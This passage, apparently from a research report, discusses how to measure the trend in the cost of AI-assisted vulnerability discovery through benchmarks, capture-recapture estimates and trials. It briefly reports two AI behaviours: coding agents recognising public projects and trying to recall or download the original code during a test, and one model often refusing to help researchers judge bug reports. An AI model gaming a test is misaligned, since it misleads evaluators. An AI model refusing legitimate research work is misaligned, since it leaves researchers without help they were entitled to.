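Duplicate rates would be informative too, because they give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, explain a method that biologists use to count animals. If one group of hunters finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both lists, the estimated total is

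N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one group finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 300. A programme could use this estimate to judge whether reports had become rarer because few flaws were left or because fewer people were looking.

The method assumes that the two groups search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. AI makes the first assumption doubtful, because Stenberg attributes duplicate reports at curl to several people running the same tools. If both groups in the example used the same model and found 40 of the same flaws, the estimate would drop to 75, even though the software had not changed. Programmes would therefore need to record which tools each hunter used.

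Aggarwal and Singh also describe a version for two consecutive searches, where developers fix the flaws from the first before the second begins. The estimate is then n₁² / (n₁ − n₂), so finding 80 flaws and then 60 implies an original total of 320. This estimate is valid only if both searches involve equal effort. If the second team worked twice as long and found 75, the formula would give 1,280.

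Programmes could also publish how many reports they rejected as invalid, as duplicates, or as flaws their own staff had already found. The last figure would show whether outside reports were falling because the company had gotten better at searching its own code. Readers could compare one year with the next if programmes reported all these numbers by severity and noted every rule change.

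## What would a reliable estimate of the trend need?

Estimating a trend in cost requires repeating the same measurement at several dates and counting all the costs of the search each time. None of the campaigns described so far provides that. Some published what they spent and others published an exact count of confirmed flaws, but hardly any searched the same software twice.

### What each search should report

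Pesoli and colleagues propose sixteen fields that every AI-assisted search should publish. Several count findings at different stages, and others record hours, failed runs and the engineering of the harness. The table groups the main fields and compares them with what Anthropic and its partners published about three campaigns.

| Field | OpenBSD | Firefox with Opus 4.6 | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
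| Candidates before filtering | no | no | yes |
| Reports sent to maintainers | no | yes | yes |
| Findings accepted | no | yes | partly |
| Severity | for a few flaws | yes | yes |
| Time to first useful finding | no | 20 minutes | no |
| Number of runs, and cost including failures | yes | no | no |
| Hours of validation | no | no | no |
| Hours of maintainer review | no | no | no |
| Harness engineering | no | no | no |

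The OpenBSD search has a total cost but no exact number of findings, and the Firefox search has an exact number of findings but no total cost, so neither gives a cost per finding to plot over time. The search of WordPress plugins has two figures that are usually missing, the time spent on checking and the time spent building the system.

Pesoli and colleagues say totals for a whole campaign are enough, so companies that worry about revealing too much could leave out exploit details and private prompts. Lbath and colleagues also want finders to publish how many targets and reports are behind each result. That would show when a company had described only its best searches.

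### A repeated test on frozen software

Even with better reporting, we would still be comparing results from different programs. To isolate the effect of the models, an organiser could freeze copies of a set of programs and give every model the same budget, harness and standard of proof. Whenever an important model came out, the organiser would run it alongside at least one older model.

The nearest existing test, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models twelve components of a December 2025 version of Windows, as compiled programs without source code. Each agent had a debugger and a disassembler, which turns machine code into something people can read, but no internet access and no hint of where to look. It could write up to three million tokens per component. A flaw counted only if it crashed Windows again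 on at least one of four fresh virtual machines. A language model then checked the explanation and removed duplicates.

The table shows the new flaws that three of the models found in each successive million tokens per component.

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | $4,318 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | $4,120 |
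| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | $208 |

GPT-6 Sol found 2.8 times as many flaws as Grok in the first million tokens and 4.6 times as many over all three million. A test with a single token budget would have shown only one of these ratios. Grok spent an average of $165 per flaw, but the only flaw it found in the last million tokens cost about $1,400, assuming its spending was even across all three million.

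With equal token budgets, the models also cost very different amounts to run, from $92 for the cheapest to $9,788 for the most expensive, Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 found 56 flaws, while GPT-6 Sol found 51 in its first million tokens for about $1,500, a reduction factor of about six for roughly the same result. But both models are recent, so the factor reflects a difference between two companies' products rather than a change over time. Running a model from 2025 through the same test would begin to show the trend.

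The harness has to stay the same too. When Kim and colleagues took away the disassembler's tools, GPT-6 Sol found 67 percent fewer flaws. The main comparison also used three different coding agents, so some of the gaps between models may come from the agents. However, better harnesses also produce savings, which a test with a fixed harness would miss. The organiser could run each new model in the fixed harness to measure progress in models, then again in the best harness available at the time to measure what a buyer gains.

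The standard of proof can also change the estimate. Of the 248 findings in the main comparison, only 189 would have counted if a single demonstration had to crash Windows in all four replays. The average cost per finding would have risen from $105 to $138. GPT-6 Sol judged the findings and was also the most successful model tested. In checks, it rejected all 30 reports that paired a real crash with a false explanation, but a long-running test should still keep the same judge throughout and have people check a sample of its decisions.

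### How large the test must be

Small tests can't measure cost ratios well. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six known flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times for $60.87, or about $12 per success, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once for $88.08. The ratio of their costs per success is about 7, but even if all the attempts were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 340.

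Running each model several times makes an estimate more reliable, because a single run misses flaws that other runs find. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran ten inexpensive models four times each on 95 flaws that AISLE's system had originally found. On average, one run found only 68 percent of the flaws that four runs found together. The test also needs flaws that some models find and others miss. In one version of *HoF-Bench*, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found 11 others, so about a third of the list was no use for comparing the models. That share will grow as models improve.

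A reliable estimate needs tests on a wide range of software, which repeated runs on the same software can't replace. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol three times with each of three disassemblers, and the two commercial ones increased its findings by 22 and 24 percent. These increases were larger than the variation between runs, but two of the twelve software components accounted for about two thirds of each increase. A different set of components might have shown no gain.

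*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025, and counted how many of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months each model found. The bugs were not limited to vulnerabilities, but the test is an example of how to compare model generations. GPT-5.4 found 11 percent of the bugs at a model cost of $655. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer and cheaper model, found 13 percent at a high reasoning setting for $55, about a twelfth as much.

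Paying someone to check the findings could erase most of that saving. GPT-5.4 produced 4,204 findings and Luna 5,017. At six minutes per finding and a hypothetical $150 an hour, checking would cost $63,060 for GPT-5.4 and $75,255 for Luna, bringing the total cost per recovered bug to about $236 with either model. Most of the findings that weren't on the list were also real bugs, so the cost per real bug would be much lower, but still almost the same for both models.

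### Memorised flaws and exhausted software

Freezing the software keeps the test equally hard for each model, but once developers publish a fix, a later model's training data may describe it, and the model could then recall the flaw instead of finding it. This is a realistic worry, since *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents sometimes recognised the public project they were working on and tried to recall or download its original code.

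Using the latest version of each program avoids most memorised fixes, but each round then has fewer easy flaws left to find, so newer models look more expensive than they are.

There are three partial remedies. The first is to count only flaws that became public after the newest model's training data ends. The second is to work out how many findings could reflect something a model had read. Kim and colleagues did this by dating the fixes in later Windows updates, and found that at most 27 of the 248 findings could. The third is to check whether agents favor bugs that maintainers fixed earlier, because those fixes had more time to enter the training data. Paina and colleagues' agents showed no such preference, which is reassuring.

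Another method is to plant flaws secretly and count how many each model misses, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and each set is safe to use for only a limited time because the companies running the models receive the code during the test.

The organiser could also draw a fresh sample of programs for each round, at random from a fixed list so that nobody can choose easy ones. The new sample may still be harder than the last, so the older models have to be run again on it. Suppose model A costs $500 per finding on the first sample and model B costs $100. A year later, on a harder sample, model B costs $300 and model C costs $60. On each sample, the newer model costs a fifth as much as the older one, so the cost per finding fell by a factor of 5 × 5 = 25 from A to C, if the ratios carry over between samples.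 Comparing A's $500 directly with C's $60 would give a factor of only about 8, because C was tested on harder programs.

Companies withdraw old models and change prices, so the organiser should include some open-weight models, which anyone can store, and record tokens as well as dollars. An ordinary fuzzer with fixed settings would be another useful reference. If it suddenly found twice as many flaws, the sample would probably have become easier, at least for fuzzing.

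### A trial with professionals

Testing models against each other doesn't show how much time or money they save compared with people. To measure this, an organiser could recruit professional vulnerability researchers and have each search some programs with AI and others without it, chosen at random. Comparing each researcher's results with and without AI matters because skill varies so much. In the ARTEMIS study, the two most productive professionals found almost twice as many valid flaws as the average.

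Everyone would get a fixed number of hours, and the organiser would count all of them, including those that produced nothing, to avoid timing only the people who finish. The result would be confirmed flaws per hour and per dollar. Both groups should have fuzzers and other ordinary tools, since the relevant baseline is a well-equipped person. Reviewers shouldn't know which reports involved AI.

If professionals found 10 flaws in 1,000 hours without AI and 50 in 1,000 hours with it, the best estimate would be a fivefold reduction in time per flaw. If the flaws turned up independently, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 2.5 to 9.9. With four times as many hours and flaws, it would narrow to between 3.6 and 7.0. At $150 an hour, the smaller trial would cost $300,000 in wages and the larger one $1.2 million. Real trials would need somewhat more hours for the same precision, because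 one productive person or one badly written program can supply many of the flaws.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The cost of the next flaw depends on how many are left, which nobody can count directly. Capture-recapture, described in the previous section, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. With the numbers in another example from Aggarwal and Singh, one search finds 41 flaws and a second finds 62, with 6 in common. About a tenth of the second list was already on the first, so the first search probably found about a tenth of all the flaws:

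N = 41 × 62 / 6 = about 424

The two lists contain 97 different flaws, which leaves about 327 to find.

With only 6 flaws in common, the estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from about 195 to 1,150. The estimate also depends on the formula. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a computer-checked proof, uses a version that adds one to each count, which gives 377 for this example. The paper also describes how errors can inflate the result. In wildlife studies, a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again. False vulnerability reports inflate the estimate in the same way. If a fifth of each list were false and the 6 shared flaws were real, removing the false reports would lower the estimate from 424 to 271.

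A more serious problem arises when both searches favour the same easy flaws. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 450 hard ones. Each search finds 80 percent of the easy flaws and 2 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 49. About 32 flaws appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy, and the formula gives

N = 49 × 49 / 32 = about 75

although the true number is 500. The searches have estimated the number of easy flaws and missed almost everything else.

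This happens with real AI searches. In the test by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the two GLM-5.3 runs averaged 121 flaws and had about 82 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 179. But all the models together found 265, so the estimate was at least 32 percent too low.

Using two different models may not solve the problem, because Paina and colleagues found that the agents they tested reported similar types of bug. Even within one type of bug, the findings from different runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. In the example with 41 and 62 flaws, an overlap 6.3 times as large would reduce the estimate from 424 to 67.

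The formula can also overestimate the number of flaws. If one team searches only the network code and another only the image code, they'll find no flaws in common, and the estimate will be infinite. An organiser could check for both errors by planting flaws. If a search finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and 60 natural ones, there are probably about 80 natural flaws in total, provided the planted ones are typical.

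### Are flaws sparse or plentiful?

Aggarwal and Singh connect these estimates to a question that the security writer Bruce Schneier raised in 2014: are software flaws sparse or plentiful? Fixing one flaw is real progress in a program that has six, but hardly matters in one that has 6,000. The answer also affects how to read a cost trend. If flaws are sparse, each successful search makes the next flaw much more expensive to find, so comparing last year's cost with this year's understates how much the tools improved. The comparison is much safer if flaws are plentiful.

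Aggarwal and Singh conclude that flaws are plentiful and that older tools were too weak to show it. Their main calculation uses a hypothetical AI system that finds 800 flaws and then another 720 with the same effort, which implies a total of 8,000. Aggarwal and Singh work for HackerOne, which sells services for finding vulnerabilities. The evidence from before AI is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits.

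Each answer may be right for different code. Among the functions that at least one model had inspected, Kim and colleagues counted 33 with a reported flaw per 1,000 in the three Windows components that read disk formats, compared with 3.2 per 1,000 elsewhere. GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in its last million tokens, which suggests that it was far from running out of flaws to find. Researchers should therefore report a test's results for each program separately, since an average could hide rising costs in one and falling costs in another.

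### From two costs to a halving time

Once we have comparable costs from two dates, we can express the trend as a halving time, the number of months in which the cost falls by half:

h = t × ln 2 / ln(C₀ / C₁)

C₀ is the earlier cost, C₁ is the later cost, and t is the time between them. If the cost per confirmed finding falls from $1,000 to $100 in 12 months, then h = 12 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about 3.6 months.

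Suppose that each cost could be wrong by a factor of two. The cost could then have fallen in a year from $500 to $200, a factor of 2.5, or from $2,000 to $50, a factor of 40. The halving time could be anywhere from 2.3 to 9.1 months.

Both costs are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions. If the errors are independent and a factor of two is the 95 percent limit for each, the range narrows a little. The table shows how the range would change with more or better measurements, assuming the cost falls at a steady rate.

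| Measurements | Uncertainty in each cost | 95% range for the halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Two, a year apart | factor of 2 | 2.5 to 6.3 months |
| Five, quarterly for one year | factor of 2 | 2.6 to 5.8 months |
| Nine, quarterly for two years | factor of 2 | 3.1 to 4.3 months |
| Two, a year apart | 20% | 3.2 to 4.1 months |

Three extra measurements within the same year improve the estimate of the trend very little. Two careful measurements are better than nine rough ones and take half as long. More dates are still useful for checking whether time and cost are falling steadily, which two points can't show.

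Full cost records also remove an error that the table doesn't account for. If both costs leave out the same proportion of the true total, the halving time stays the same. But people often leave out costs that don't fall with the price of the model. If each finding also needed $200 of checking in both years, the true costs would be $1,200 and $300 instead of $1,000 and $100, and the halving time would be 6 months instead of 3.6.

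Lbath and colleagues project that the cost per validated finding will eventually fall by a factor of 4.7 a year, halving every 5.4 months. They took that rate from Epoch AI's work on how quickly a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper. It's a reasonable placeholder, but it's based on the general price of AI, so it wouldn't reflect a bottleneck in checking findings.

### Who could collect the data

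A university group, a government institute or an industry body could afford to run the models. Kim and colleagues' main comparison cost about $26,000 in model fees, an average of $3,700 per model. At that rate, running four models three times each every quarter would cost about $180,000 a year, not counting the machines and the people needed to check the results.

AI companies have the best access to new models, and Kim and colleagues report that several, including OpenAI for GPT-6.2, already use the Windows test. But a company that can run a test as often as it likes can tune its model to do well on it. An outside organiser should keep part of the software private and publish every result. It would also need permission to run models without their usual cyber safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute has had. Otherwise, a refusal would look like a failure to find anything. GPT-5.6 Sol,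 for example, often refused to help Paina and colleagues judge bug reports.

Testing current software produces real vulnerabilities, which the organiser has to report and keep secret while developers work on fixes, commonly for 90 days. In the Windows test, 146 of the defects still crashed a version released nine months later. The organiser can publish counts, costs and hours straight away, but outsiders can't check the findings until the details are public. The waiting period is also becoming less secure. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

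Several groups already collect part of the data. The Berkeley Vulnerability Initiative maintains a daily census of CVEs credited to AI agents, according to Simecek and colleagues. VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found flaws by combining the Berkeley data with its own record of Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Patch the Planet, the open-source programme that OpenAI supports, had reported 2,118 flaws by November, of which developers had fixed 506. These sources count findings and repairs but don't record what anyone spent.

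Outside bodies could start filling that gap without waiting for a new test. The CVE Program could add a standard field for the tool that found a flaw, as Lbath and colleagues recommend. Centres that coordinate disclosure could publish how often two people report the same flaw, which would provide the overlap data needed for capture-recapture estimates. Maintainers of a few large projects could log their review hours for one month a year.

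Companies are most sensitive about their spending, so they could report it privately to whoever collects the data, who would publish only totals. Each company would report its quarterly spending on models and staff, the number of programs it searched, and the number of flaws that maintainers accepted. Ten companies would be enough to start tracking costs, as long as the same ten answered every quarter. If a company with easier targets joined halfway through, the average cost of finding a flaw would fall even if nobody's tools had improved.
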